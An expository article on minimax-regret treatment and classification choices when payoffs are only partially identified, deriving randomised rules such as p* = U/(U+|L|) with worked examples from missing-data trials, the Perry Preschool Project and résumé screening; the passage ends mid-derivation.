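# Minimax-regret decisions under partial identification: when and why to randomise

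## Choosing when a payoff is known only to lie in an interval

Minimax regret is a criterion for choosing between actions when nobody can tell which is better and the decision-maker has no probabilities to put on the possibilities. Economists and statisticians apply it mostly to treatment and policy choices, such as whether to replace a standard drug or open a preschool programme. Partial identification is one reason such choices stay hard even with plenty of data. It means that even unlimited data, combined with the assumptions the decision-maker is willing to make, would narrow a quantity to a set of values rather than a single value. In such cases, minimax regret often recommends choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on the ends of that set.

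The simplest case has two actions. Action 0 keeps a status quo and action 1 replaces it with an innovation. Each action has a payoff, such as the share of patients who recover, and the *welfare contrast* is the payoff of action 1 minus the payoff of action 0. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who wants the highest average welfare in a population. This planner's best action depends only on the sign of the contrast. Everyone should get the innovation if the contrast is positive, and nobody should if it is negative. A planner can therefore be very unsure how much better an innovation is and still know to adopt it, but the choice becomes difficult when the sign is in doubt.

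### Sampling error and identification

Sampling error can put the sign in doubt. Researchers observe only a sample of the people they want to know about, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different answer. They usually express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in, for example, 95% of repeated samples. As the sample grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point.

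An identification problem is the uncertainty that would remain even without sampling error. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the distinction between sampling and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed assuming that we know the full probability distribution of the observations and asking what we still could not work out. Sometimes we could narrow an unknown quantity only to a range. This range is the *identified interval* [L, U], which contains every value consistent with the population distribution of the data and the assumptions.

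Missing data give the easiest example. Suppose researchers give the innovation to 1,000 randomly chosen patients and record whether each one recovers. They lose touch with 200 of them, and of the 800 they can follow, 480 recover. If none of the missing patients recovered, the overall rate is 480/1,000, or 0.48. If all of them did, it is 680/1,000, or 0.68. In symbols,

P(recover) = P(recover | seen) × P(seen) + P(recover | missing) × P(missing) = 0.60 × 0.80 + m × 0.20,

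where the recovery rate m among the missing could be anything from 0 to 1. The width of the interval equals the missing share, here 0.20. These bounds are tight, meaning that nobody could pull them inward using the same data alone. The reason, according to *Estimating Treatment Effects with Missings Not At Random in the Estimand Framework* (2025), is that one can construct a population that fits the data and has m = 0, and another that fits equally well and has m = 1.

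In a trial of 1,000 patients, sampling error puts a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points around each bound. With 100,000 patients the margin is only about 0.3 points, but the trial loses touch with about 20,000 of them, so the bounds are still 20 points apart. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) separate the two problems by using k for half the width of the identified interval and σ (sigma) for the standard error of the estimate of its centre. Here k stays at 0.10 however many patients enrol, while σ falls towards zero as the trial grows.

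Researchers can reduce the interval to a point by assuming that dropping out is unrelated to recovery. The outcomes are then "missing at random", and the missing patients recover at the same rate as the others, 0.60. Manski regards this assumption as rarely credible when people leave a study of their own accord. Some patients stop answering because they feel fine, others because they are too ill. Even if the assumption is true, a large sample may not help researchers who don't know that it is. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) shows that if confidence intervals must remain valid without anyone knowing how far missingness depends on the outcome, their worst-case length does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, even when the data are missing completely at random.

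*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) explains that a stronger assumption or a different kind of data can narrow the interval. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, but many assumptions are useful without being strong enough to give a single number. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians give three separate bounds on the probability that a patient survives: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three clinicians' patients are assumed to have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves only 0.5 to 0.6. The second and third ranges set these limits, so the first contributes nothing even though it is the narrowest.

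### Treatments that people did not receive

Data on a treatment's effect are always incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a person under the treatment they did not get. Suppose doctors gave half their patients a new treatment and 70% recovered, while 50% of the other half recovered on the standard one. The 20-point difference might be the effect of the treatment, or the doctors might have picked healthier patients for it. Filling in the missing outcomes with all zeros or all ones, as before, puts the recovery rate between 0.35 and 0.85 if everyone got the new treatment, and between 0.25 and 0.75 if everyone got the standard one. The welfare contrast therefore lies between −0.40 and 0.60.

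This interval contains zero, and Manski (1999) proved in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* that it always does when one makes no assumption about how people came to receive their treatments. The reason is that nothing in the data rules out the possibility that each patient would have had the same outcome under the other treatment, in which case the contrast is zero.

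Randomised trials remove this problem for the question they were designed to answer, but they can leave it unsolved for a related question. The Perry Preschool Project was an experimental high-quality preschool programme for disadvantaged African-American children in the 1960s (Heckman and Karapakula, 2019, *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*). The high-school graduation rate was 0.67 among the children in the programme and 0.49 in the control group. Sampling error aside (the programme group had only about sixty children), these figures estimate the graduation rate if the programme were compulsory and if it did not exist. A government might well prefer to offer places and let parents decide. *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation* (Manski, 1993) used the project to examine what a trial implies about policies under which treatment varies from person to person. If the programme were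 offered but not compulsory, the graduation rate could be anywhere between 0.16 and 1. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) repeats this result for education researchers.

The bounds follow from the trial's graduation rates, which were 67% with preschool and 49% without it. In the worst case, every family for whom the choice matters chooses wrongly, so the only children who graduate are those who would do so with or without preschool. We can't tell from the trial how many such children there are, but the two rates add up to 116%, so they must be at least 16% of all children. In the best case, every family chooses well, and all the children could graduate, since each might be in at least one of the two groups.

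The graduation rate would fall between 0.49 and 0.67, as most people expect, if preschool never makes a child worse off, or if parents in effect decide at random whether to send their children. Without one of these assumptions, the difference in that rate between offering the programme and having none could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.51. The lower end is hard to believe as a forecast, because it requires that a third of the children would graduate only if they stayed out of preschool, and that their parents all send them. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to add an assumption, but the narrower range then depends on that assumption as well as on the trial.

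### When the interval settles the choice

An identified interval complicates the decision only when the known payoff of the alternative falls inside it. In the earlier trial with missing patients, the innovation's recovery rate lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Suppose the recovery rate under the status quo is known from long experience.

- At a status-quo rate of 0.40, the welfare contrast lies between 0.08 and 0.28. The whole interval is above zero, and the innovation is better whatever happened to the missing patients.
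- At 0.70, the contrast lies between −0.22 and −0.02. The whole interval is below zero, and the status quo is better.
- At 0.55, the contrast lies between −0.07 and 0.13. The interval contains zero, and the better action is unknown.

When the interval for the difference in payoff between two actions lies entirely on one side of zero, one action is better in every possible state of the world. Decision theorists say that it *dominates* the other, and they agree that nobody should choose a dominated action. The width of the interval doesn't matter here. If the status-quo rate is 0.40, for example, a 20-point range for the alternative's rate doesn't affect the choice as long as the whole range is above or below 0.40.

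The choice is hard when the interval contains zero, because each action is then better in some states and worse in others. A larger sample of the same kind may not change that. If the decision-maker also has no single probability distribution over the states, the problem is one of *ambiguity*, a term economists take from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. No action is then provably the best, so the decision-maker can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

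### Three criteria on one table

The status-quo recovery rate is still 0.55, or 55 recoveries per 100 patients. The innovation could yield anywhere from 48 to 68 recoveries per 100, but the comparison needs only these two endpoints because the worst payoffs and largest regrets occur there. For now, the decision-maker must choose one action without randomising.

| | Innovation at its worst | Innovation at its best | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
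|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 55 | 55 | 55 | 13 |
| Adopt the innovation | 48 | 68 | 48 | 7 |

A *Bayesian* decision-maker puts a subjective probability on each state and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With even odds on the two ends of the interval, the innovation has an expected payoff of 58, against 55 for the status quo, so the Bayesian adopts it. If the probability of the good end is only 0.2, the innovation's expected payoff falls to 52 and the Bayesian keeps the status quo. The two actions have equal expected payoffs when that probability is 0.35. This method works well for anyone who has such a probability and can defend it, but the trial records do not supply one because they contain nothing about the missing patients.

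*Maximin* doesn't require probabilities. The decision-maker finds the lowest payoff of each action and picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are 55 for the status quo and 48 for the innovation, so the decision-maker keeps the status quo. Statisticians often work with losses instead of payoffs and call the same idea *minimax expected loss*, which means picking the rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. If the loss is the number of patients who fail to recover, the largest losses are 45 for the status quo and 52 for the innovation, and the choice is the same. The innovation's highest possible payoff doesn't affect the choice. Even if the innovation might cure all 100 patients, a maximin decision-maker would refuse it because it might cure only 48.

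*Minimax regret* also does without probabilities, but it compares each action with the choice of an oracle, a hypothetical decision-maker who knows the true state and so always picks the better action. The *regret* of an action in a given state is the oracle's payoff minus the action's payoff in that state. If the innovation is at its best, keeping the status quo forgoes 68 − 55 = 13 recoveries. If it is at its worst, adopting it loses 55 − 48 = 7. The criterion picks the rule whose largest possible expected regret is smallest, which here means adopting the innovation. (Expected regret is the same as regret unless the rule involves chance or sampling.) Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker could owe if they had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment for what they lost by it.

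Maximin and minimax regret therefore lead to opposite choices in the same table. People sometimes confuse the two criteria, and they coincide in special cases, particularly when the oracle's payoff is the same in every state. In the table, the oracle's payoff is 55 in one state and 68 in the other.

Minimax regret can favour the status quo as well as the innovation. When the status-quo payoff is known and randomising is not allowed, the rule is to keep the status quo if its payoff is above the middle of the innovation's range, which here is 58, and to adopt the innovation if it is below. In an illustration by Manski, pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average under the existing curriculum, and could complete anything from 0 to 4 under a new one. Adopting the new curriculum risks a regret of up to 2.7 grades and refusing it risks up to 1.3, so a school district that must choose one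 curriculum for everybody keeps the existing one.

The ban on randomising matters a good deal for minimax regret. In the table, every action has a largest regret of at least 7, but randomising with suitable probabilities can keep the largest expected regret below 7.

### Wald, Savage and Manski

These ideas come from two literatures that had little contact for decades. Starting in 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald recast statistics as a theory of what to do as well as what to conclude. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces how he built this theory from loss functions and the minimax principle, and later noticed its similarity to John von Neumann's two-person games, with Nature as the opponent. Wald set out the general theory in his 1950 book. He claimed only that minimax was "a reasonable solution". Leonard Savage proposed the regret version in 1951 but later turned against minimax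 rules in general, listing them in the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics* among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

Econometricians took up identification but, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), did not embrace Wald's decision theory. For most of the twentieth century, they also treated a quantity as either identified or not. Bounds appeared occasionally, as in Ragnar Frisch's 1934 work on measurement error and a 1954 proposal by William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later downplayed the proposal because the possible errors were too large for it to be useful. Systematic work on partial identification began only around 1990.

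Manski (2000) brought the two lines of work together in *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity*, arguing that an identification problem creates ambiguity for the decision-maker. Regret was not yet part of the programme; the conference paper from the year before discusses maximin and Bayes rules but not minimax regret. Opocher dates the current literature on policy choice to a 2004 paper by Manski, which applied the decision theory of Wald and Savage to the choice of treatments. By 2007 Manski was using minimax regret for a planner who can divide a population between two treatments, and had found that the planner should give each treatment to some people when unable to tell which is better.

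## The minimax-regret choice between two actions

Suppose that the decision-maker knows the exact identified interval [L, U] for the welfare contrast, as someone with an unlimited sample would. L is below zero and U is above it, so either action could be better. The decision-maker picks action 1 with probability p and action 0 with probability 1 − p, using something unrelated to the state of the world, such as a random-number generator. A short calculation then gives the best p.

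### Two lines that cross

Let t be the true contrast. If t is positive, the oracle picks action 1. The decision-maker makes a mistake only when the generator picks action 0, which happens with probability 1 − p and results in a loss of t, so the expected regret is (1 − p)t. If t is negative, the mistake is to pick action 1, and the expected regret is p|t|. In both cases, expected regret is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. Manski shows that the same is true of rules that use sample data.

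The decision-maker doesn't know t and so looks for the worst case. Among positive contrasts the worst is U, because (1 − p)t grows with t. Among negative contrasts it is L, for the same reason. Values inside the interval drop out, and the largest expected regret is whichever is greater of

(1 − p)U and p|L|.

As p goes from 0 to 1, (1 − p)U falls in a straight line from U to zero, while p|L| rises in a straight line from zero to |L|. To the left of the point where the lines cross, (1 − p)U is the greater, and raising p reduces it. To the right, p|L| is the greater, and raising p makes it worse. The maximum is therefore lowest at the crossing, where (1 − p)U = p|L|. Solving for p gives

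p* = U / (U + |L|),

and the largest expected regret at that point is U|L| / (U + |L|).

Take L = −1 and U = 3. Then p* = 3/4, and the largest expected regret is also 3/4.

| Probability of action 1 | Expected regret if the contrast is 3 | Expected regret if the contrast is −1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
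| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Always choosing action 0 risks a regret of up to 3, and always choosing action 1 risks up to 1. A fair coin risks up to 1.50, which is worse than always choosing action 1. In this example, randomising does better than always choosing action 1 only if the probability of choosing action 1 is above two-thirds.

Randomising can at most halve the largest regret of the best single action, because U|L| / (U + |L|) is never less than half the smaller of U and |L|. It halves that regret when U and |L| are equal, but reduces it by only 1% when U is 99 times |L|. In the trial with missing patients, where L is −7 and U is 13 recoveries per 100, p* is 13/20, or 0.65. The largest expected regret is then 4.55, compared with 7 for always adopting the innovation.

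These figures are averages over the possible draws. With L = −1 and U = 3, once the generator has picked action 1, the decision-maker's regret is either 0 or 1. A planner with a large population can avoid this risk by giving action 1 to a fraction p* of the people and action 0 to the rest. If one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, the average regret per person is then at most 0.75, regardless of any draw (whether such a split is fair is a separate matter). The arithmetic is the same for randomising and for splitting the population, as long as the planner cares only about the average payoff.

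Some planners may value the average outcome nonlinearly, for example by minding a drop from a low survival rate more than an equal drop from a high one. The lines then become curves, but Manski (2005) proved in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* that the result still holds if welfare is any increasing function of the average outcome. If each of the two treatments is better in some state, and the two worst-regret curves have no jumps, one curve rises, the other falls, and they cross exactly once. The minimax-regret planner therefore always gives each treatment to some people, but the fraction depends on the welfare function. For a planner who values the logarithm of the recovery rate, Manski's formula gives the innovation a share of 0.60 in the missing-patients trial, compared with 0.65 for a planner who values the rate itself.

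### When the probability is one half

It is tempting to suppose that someone who can't tell which of two actions is better should toss a fair coin. Minimax regret leads to a fair coin only if U = |L|, that is, only if the interval is symmetric about zero. Writing c for the centre of the interval and k for half its width makes this easier to see, because the formula becomes

p* = 1/2 + c/(2k).

The probability is one half when c is zero, and it moves away from one half in proportion to c. (This is for regrets that grow with the size of the contrast. Losses that depend only on its sign can lead back to one half for asymmetric intervals too.)

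In the trial with missing patients, the innovation's recovery rate lies between 0.48 and 0.68. If the status-quo rate is 0.58, the contrast lies between −0.10 and 0.10, and p* is 0.50. At lower status-quo rates p* rises, to 0.65 at a rate of 0.55 and 0.90 at 0.50. It reaches 1 at 0.48, where the innovation can no longer be worse, and stays at 1 for any lower rate. At higher status-quo rates p* falls, to 0.15 at a rate of 0.65 and 0 at 0.68. It changes continuously with the status-quo rate, whereas a decision-maker who may not randomise would switch from one action to the other at 0.58. Two analysts who disagree slightly about the bounds will therefore disagree only slightly about p*. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, write the rule as U/(U − L), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. They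 credit Manski with the finding that no other rule attains minimax regret when the decision-maker knows the interval.

Widening the interval without moving its centre pulls p* towards one half. With the centre at 3 recoveries per 100, a half-width of 10 gives 0.65 and a half-width of 30 gives 0.55, while any half-width below 3 leaves the interval entirely above zero and p* at 1. But having no evidence about an innovation is not the same as having a symmetric interval. Suppose the outcome is success or failure, the status quo succeeds at a known rate a, and the innovation's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The contrast then lies between −a and 1 − a, and p* is 1 − a. This case appears in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024), which credits it to work by Jörg Stoye in 2009. A status quo that cures 20% of patients leaves 80% of them for the untested innovation,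 and one that cures 90% leaves 10%. (The 2024 paper also proves that an evaluator averse to inequality would give the innovation to a larger fraction than one who is neutral about it.)

Manski's school district faces a similar choice. The new curriculum could yield anything from 0 to 4 grades, while the existing one yields 2.7. If the district can split its pupils, it assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of them to the new curriculum, which reduces the largest regret from 1.3 grades to about 0.88.

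Many people will find it odd to give an untested drug to one patient in ten when the existing one cures 90%, probably because they know that most new drugs don't beat such a record. That knowledge affects the formula only if it narrows the interval, because the formula uses only the two ends and gives a far-fetched end as much weight as a plausible one. For example, the Perry Preschool data put the effect of offering preschool places between −0.33 and 0.51, which gives a p* of 0.61. If preschool never makes a child worse off, the effect lies between 0 and 0.18, and p* rises to 1.

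### A game against Nature

The same rule solves a two-player game, which gives a second proof that p* is the best possible. The chooser plays against Nature, an imaginary player who picks the true state. The chooser picks an action without knowing the state and loses an amount equal to the regret. Nature gains the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. With L = −1 and U = 3, the chooser's losses are as follows.

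| | Contrast is 3 | Contrast is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose action 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Choose action 1 | 0 | 1 |

Nature can randomise too, picking the state with contrast 3 with probability q. Action 0 then has expected regret 3q, and action 1 has expected regret 1 − q. The chooser would reply with whichever action has the lower expected regret, so Nature chooses q to make that lower value as large as possible. The two are equal at this maximum, where q = 1/4 and each action has expected regret 0.75.

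Nature's probabilities are a prior over states, as a Bayesian would use. This is the *worst prior*, the one least favourable to the chooser. It puts weight 1/4 on a contrast of 3 and 3/4 on a contrast of −1, so the average contrast is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. A chooser who believed this prior would expect the same payoff from both actions and so be indifferent between them.

This indifference proves that p = 0.75 is optimal. Averaged over the two states with the worst prior's weights, each action has an expected regret of 0.75, and so does any mixture of them. An average can't be greater than the largest number in it, so for every p, at least one state must produce an expected regret of 0.75 or more. No rule can therefore have a largest expected regret below 0.75, and p = 0.75 achieves that figure.

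For a general interval, the worst prior puts weight |L|/(U + |L|) on U and U/(U + |L|) on L. It has mean zero and gives a lower bound of U|L|/(U + |L|) on the largest regret, which is the value where the lines cross. Other priors give weaker bounds. For example, even odds on contrasts of −1 and 1 also have mean zero, but they give a bound of only 0.5. Even odds on −1 and 3 give the same bound, because always choosing action 1 then gives an expected regret of 0.5.

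The rule picks action 1 with probability 3/4, even though the worst prior puts probability 3/4 on the state in which action 0 is better. These probabilities are consistent because neither is a belief about which action is better. The rule favours action 1 because missing a gain of 3 causes more regret than suffering a loss of 1. For the same reason, a prior probability of only 1/4 on the state with contrast 3 is enough to give the two actions equal expected regret.

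A Bayesian could not arrive at 0.75 by maximising expected payoff alone. Manski points out that a Bayesian planner who maximises the average outcome gives everyone the treatment with the higher expected payoff, and splits the population only if the two are tied. Under the worst prior they are tied, so every p is equally good, including 0 and 1. The probability 0.75 is special only because it also makes expected regret equal in the two states, which leaves Nature indifferent between them. At any other p, expected regret would exceed 0.75 in one of the states.

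Choosing as though an opponent had picked the state needs a justification, because the contrast between two drugs doesn't depend on what a health agency decides. Wald, who introduced the game in 1945, conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the statistician's losses. According to Giocoli, Wald argued only that since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

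Savage offered another interpretation, one that needs no opponent, in a 1951 review of Wald's book. He thought that an individual would always have personal probabilities to go by, but that the members of a group may disagree about theirs. Suppose one member is certain that the contrast is 3 and another that it is −1. If the group picks action 1 with probability 0.75, each of them thinks the group is giving up 0.75 compared with the right choice. At any other probability, one of them would think it was giving up more. Savage regarded the rule as a compromise that does the least violence to anyone's opinion, and noted that the members often give up equal amounts under it. He also admitted that it is hard to say whose opinions are reasonable enough to count. An identified interval partly answers this, since it excludes opinions that contradict the data or the assumptions the group has accepted.

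### When both payoffs are unknown

So far the uncertainty has concerned only the contrast. Often researchers have a separate interval for each action. Suppose the payoff of treatment A lies in [L_A, U_A], the payoff of treatment B lies in [L_B, U_B], and any combination of the two is possible. On a graph with one payoff on each axis, the possible states fill a rectangle. Manski gives the minimax-regret rule for a planner who can split a population when neither treatment dominates, which requires U_B to be above L_A and U_A to be above L_B. The share that gets B is

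(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)],

and everyone else gets A.

This is the earlier formula with the contrast, B's payoff minus A's, written out. The contrast is greatest at the corner of the rectangle where B's payoff is highest and A's is lowest, so U = U_B − L_A. It is lowest at the opposite corner, so |L| = U_A − L_B. The other two corners don't affect the answer. If A is a status quo with a known payoff, L_A = U_A and the rectangle shrinks to a line.

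In the earlier example, doctors gave half their patients a new treatment, and the bounds on the recovery rate were 0.35 to 0.85 for the new treatment and 0.25 to 0.75 for the standard one. The new treatment's share is therefore (0.85 − 0.25)/[(0.85 − 0.25) + (0.75 − 0.35)] = 0.60, and the largest regret is 0.24. Giving everyone the new treatment would raise it to 0.40.

The share of 0.60 can be read directly from the records. When outcomes are successes and failures, the denominator is always 1 without further assumptions. The new treatment's share is then the fraction of all patients who either recovered on the new treatment (35%) or failed to recover on the standard one (25%). The remaining 40% recovered on the standard treatment or failed to recover on the new one. The planner therefore divides the population in proportion to the number of patients whose outcomes favour each treatment.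 If the doctors gave the new treatment to healthier patients, this comparison is biased, and the planner can correct for that only with an assumption about how the doctors chose.

The rectangle formula can give the wrong answer when the two payoffs depend on the same unknown. Suppose A's survival rate lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and B's between 0.4 and 0.8, both depending on how severe a disease is. The formula gives B a share of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. But if B saves 10 more patients in every 100 at every level of severity, the contrast is always 0.1 and everyone should get B. The formula includes the corner where A's rate is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, which is impossible here. In such cases the planner should work out the interval for the contrast directly, not from the separate ranges.

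### Maximin and the status quo

Maximin gives a very different rule for the same interval. Suppose the status quo has a known payoff a, and the decision-maker chooses the innovation with probability p or assigns it to a share p of the population. The lowest possible expected payoff is a − p|L|. This falls as p rises, so maximin sets p = 0 and keeps everyone on the status quo, even when randomising or splitting the population is allowed. If L is −1, maximin keeps the status quo whether U is 3 or 3,000, while the minimax-regret p* rises from 0.75 to more than 0.999.

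Manski calls maximin "ultra-conservative" because it keeps the whole population on the status quo if the innovation is inferior, however slightly, in even one feasible state. It does protect the lowest payoff. In the trial with missing patients, keeping the status quo guarantees 55 recoveries per 100, whereas giving the innovation to 65% of patients guarantees only 50.45 but could yield as many as 63.45. Maximin is a sensible rule for someone who would regard any result below 55 as a disaster. It is much harder to defend when L is −0.01 recoveries and U is 40, yet it keeps everyone on the status quo in that case too.

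Maximin favours a known payoff more than it favours the status quo as such. When both payoffs are unknown, it again assigns everyone to the treatment with the higher lower bound, whatever the upper bounds are. In the example of the doctors, that is the new treatment, with a lower bound of 0.35 compared with 0.25 for the standard one.

Savage had made a related complaint in the 1951 review. Wald's version of the rule could be applied to plain losses, so that a bad outcome counted against an action even if no other action would have done better. Savage instead measured loss by what is now called regret. Savage wrote of the version with plain losses that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested", as Giocoli reports. The most damaging point was that, in some problems, a person who followed that version would act the same as someone who knew nothing, no matter how much they experimented.

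Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of treatment problems with partial identification and normally distributed sampling error. Before seeing any data, the decision-maker compares plans, such as "adopt the innovation if the trial result is above some threshold", by their average payoff over repeated samples. In states where the innovation is no better than the status quo, no plan can beat keeping the status quo. If the status quo's lowest payoff occurs in one of those states, as it must when its payoff is the same in every state, then no plan has a higher lowest payoff than ignoring the data and keeping the status quo. Even a plan that adopts the innovation only after spectacular results does no better, because luck will occasionally produce such results for a bad innovation.

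Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both payoffs are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically gives no guidance, because every plan has the same unlimited worst case. They also mention a debate about whether minimax regret can suffer from the same extreme pessimism, to which Giovanni Parmigiani contributed in 1992 and Evan Sadler in 2015. They think the problem is more serious for maximin in models that describe real decisions, since a series of studies has found minimax-regret rules for such models that do respond to the data.

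## Why classification can call for equal probabilities

When payoffs lie in an interval, minimax regret leads to a fair coin only if the interval is symmetric about zero, but in some classification problems it does so for every interval with zero inside it. Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, study how to assign a case to class 1 or class 0 when the right class depends only on the sign of an unknown number. Their running example is an employer deciding from a résumé whether to interview an applicant.

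### When only the sign matters

The unknown number is a score, or *index*, that adds up features of the résumé. In Horowitz and Lee's application, it is the applicant's grade-point average (GPA), plus a bonus for an internship at a prestigious firm, minus a cutoff. The applicant warrants a callback if the index is positive and does not if it is negative. The index is positive when the probability that an employer would be interested in such an applicant is above a threshold τ (tau), which Horowitz and Lee set at one half here.

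Nobody knows the exact size of the bonus or the height of the bar, so an applicant's index is known only to lie in an identified interval [c_L, c_U]. Horowitz and Lee compute this interval by linear programming from ratings of other résumés. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, the employer knows which decision is right. If c_L is negative and c_U is positive, either decision could be right.

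So far this is the same as choosing between two treatments, but the loss from a mistake is different. Horowitz and Lee assume that interviewing an unsuitable applicant causes the same loss whether the index is −0.01 or −5, and that missing a suitable one causes the same loss whether the index is 0.01 or 5. Four loss values are then enough to describe the whole problem.

| | Applicant warrants a callback | Applicant does not |
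|---|---|---|
| Call back | C_b⁺ | C⁻ |
| Do not call back | C⁺ | C_b⁻ |

C_b⁺ and C_b⁻ are the costs of the two correct decisions. They need not be zero, since even a well-judged interview takes up someone's afternoon. C⁻ is the cost of a *false positive*, a callback for an applicant who does not warrant one, and C⁺ is the cost of a *false negative*, a missed applicant who does. The oracle always pays the cost of the correct decision, so the regrets are the differences within each column:

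Reg_FP = C⁻ − C_b⁻ and Reg_FN = C⁺ − C_b⁺.

Both are positive, because in each state the mistake costs more than the correct decision.

### Deriving the probability

Let p be the probability of a callback, and suppose that zero lies strictly inside the interval. If the applicant warrants a callback, the employer misses them with probability 1 − p, and the expected regret is (1 − p)Reg_FN. If the applicant does not warrant one, the employer wastes an interview with probability p, and the expected regret is p Reg_FP. One line falls as p rises and the other climbs, as in the treatment problem, and the larger of the two is lowest where they cross. This gives

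p* = Reg_FN / (Reg_FP + Reg_FN),

which is Theorem 4.2 in Horowitz and Lee's paper. It is the formula U / (U + |L|) with Reg_FN in place of U and Reg_FP in place of |L|. The ends of the index interval have dropped out. All that matters about them is that both signs are possible, because moving the index from 0.01 to 5 adds nothing to the cost of missing the applicant.

If the two errors have the same regret R, p* is one half, and the expected regret is R/2 in both states.

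When the two mistakes cause unequal regret, the employer favours the action whose mistake would cause less. If missing a good applicant causes three times the regret of a wasted interview, p* is 0.75, and if it causes nine times the regret, p* is 0.90. Only the ratio of the two regrets matters, so the employer doesn't have to put a money value on either mistake.

As in the treatment problem, 1 − p* is also the break-even point for a Bayesian employer, who would call back anyone more likely than that to warrant a callback.

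Equal probabilities can also come from a symmetric interval, which is easy to confuse with the case where both errors are equally bad. Opocher describes an example that Jörg Stoye worked out in 2009. A planner uses data from a finite trial to choose a treatment for people at each exact value of a continuous characteristic, such as blood pressure, but makes no assumption about how similarly people with nearby values respond. No trial participant has exactly the same blood pressure as the person being treated, so the trial gives no information about that person's response. Each treatment's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the contrast could be anything from −1 to 1. The minimax-regret planner therefore ignores the trial and gives everyone each treatment with probability one half. If this planner learned the status quo's success rate, the probability would generally move away from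 one half, whereas the employer for whom both errors are equally bad would keep using equal probabilities whatever they learned, as long as zero stayed inside the interval.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions

The first version of Horowitz and Lee's paper, dated July 2025, assigned one cost to both correct decisions and another to both mistakes, so the solution was always to toss a fair coin. The August 2026 revision allows all four costs to differ, which gives the formula above, with the fair coin as a special case.

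The generalisation matters in practice because tossing a fair coin can be worse than not randomising at all, as it can with payoffs. If missing an applicant causes more than twice the regret of a wasted interview, the employer would do better to call everybody back than to toss a fair coin.

The two versions also treat the ends of the interval differently. Under the 2025 rule, the employer tossed a coin even if one end was exactly zero. Under the revised rule, the employer calls the applicant back if the interval runs from 0 to 0.8 and rejects them if it runs from −0.8 to 0. Horowitz and Lee now set the regret of both decisions to zero when the index is exactly zero, so if the index lies between −0.8 and 0, rejecting the applicant is never a mistake, whereas calling them back may be one. If the interval is the single point zero, neither decision is a mistake, and Horowitz and Lee break the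 tie by rejecting the applicant.

### Minimising the largest expected loss instead

An employer might prefer to minimise the largest expected cost itself, without comparing it to the oracle's. If the applicant warrants a callback, the expected cost is

p C_b⁺ + (1 − p)C⁺ = C⁺ − p Reg_FN.

If the applicant does not, it is

p C⁻ + (1 − p)C_b⁻ = C_b⁻ + p Reg_FP.

These lines have the same slopes as the regret lines but start from different heights. They cross at

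p = (C⁺ − C_b⁻) / (Reg_FP + Reg_FN),

and if this comes out below 0 or above 1, the best p is 0 or 1.

Suppose that a correct callback costs nothing and that a correct rejection costs 2, because the post stays empty while the search goes on. Missing a good applicant costs 6. Interviewing an unsuitable one costs 5, which is 2 for the continued search plus 3 for the wasted interview. Then C_b⁺ = 0, C_b⁻ = 2, C⁺ = 6 and C⁻ = 5, so Reg_FN = 6 and Reg_FP = 3.

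| Probability of a callback | Expected cost if warranted | Expected cost if not | Largest expected cost | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4/9 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The employer calls the applicant back with probability 2/3 under minimax regret and 4/9 under minimax expected loss, so a callback is likely under the first rule and unlikely under the second. The
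probabilities differ because an unsuitable applicant causes a loss of 2 even when the employer makes the right decision. Regret excludes this loss because no decision could avoid it. Expected loss includes it, so the employer calls back less often to guard against the applicant being unsuitable.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows when they agree. The probability for expected loss minus the probability for regret is

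(C_b⁺ − C_b⁻) / (Reg_FP + Reg_FN),

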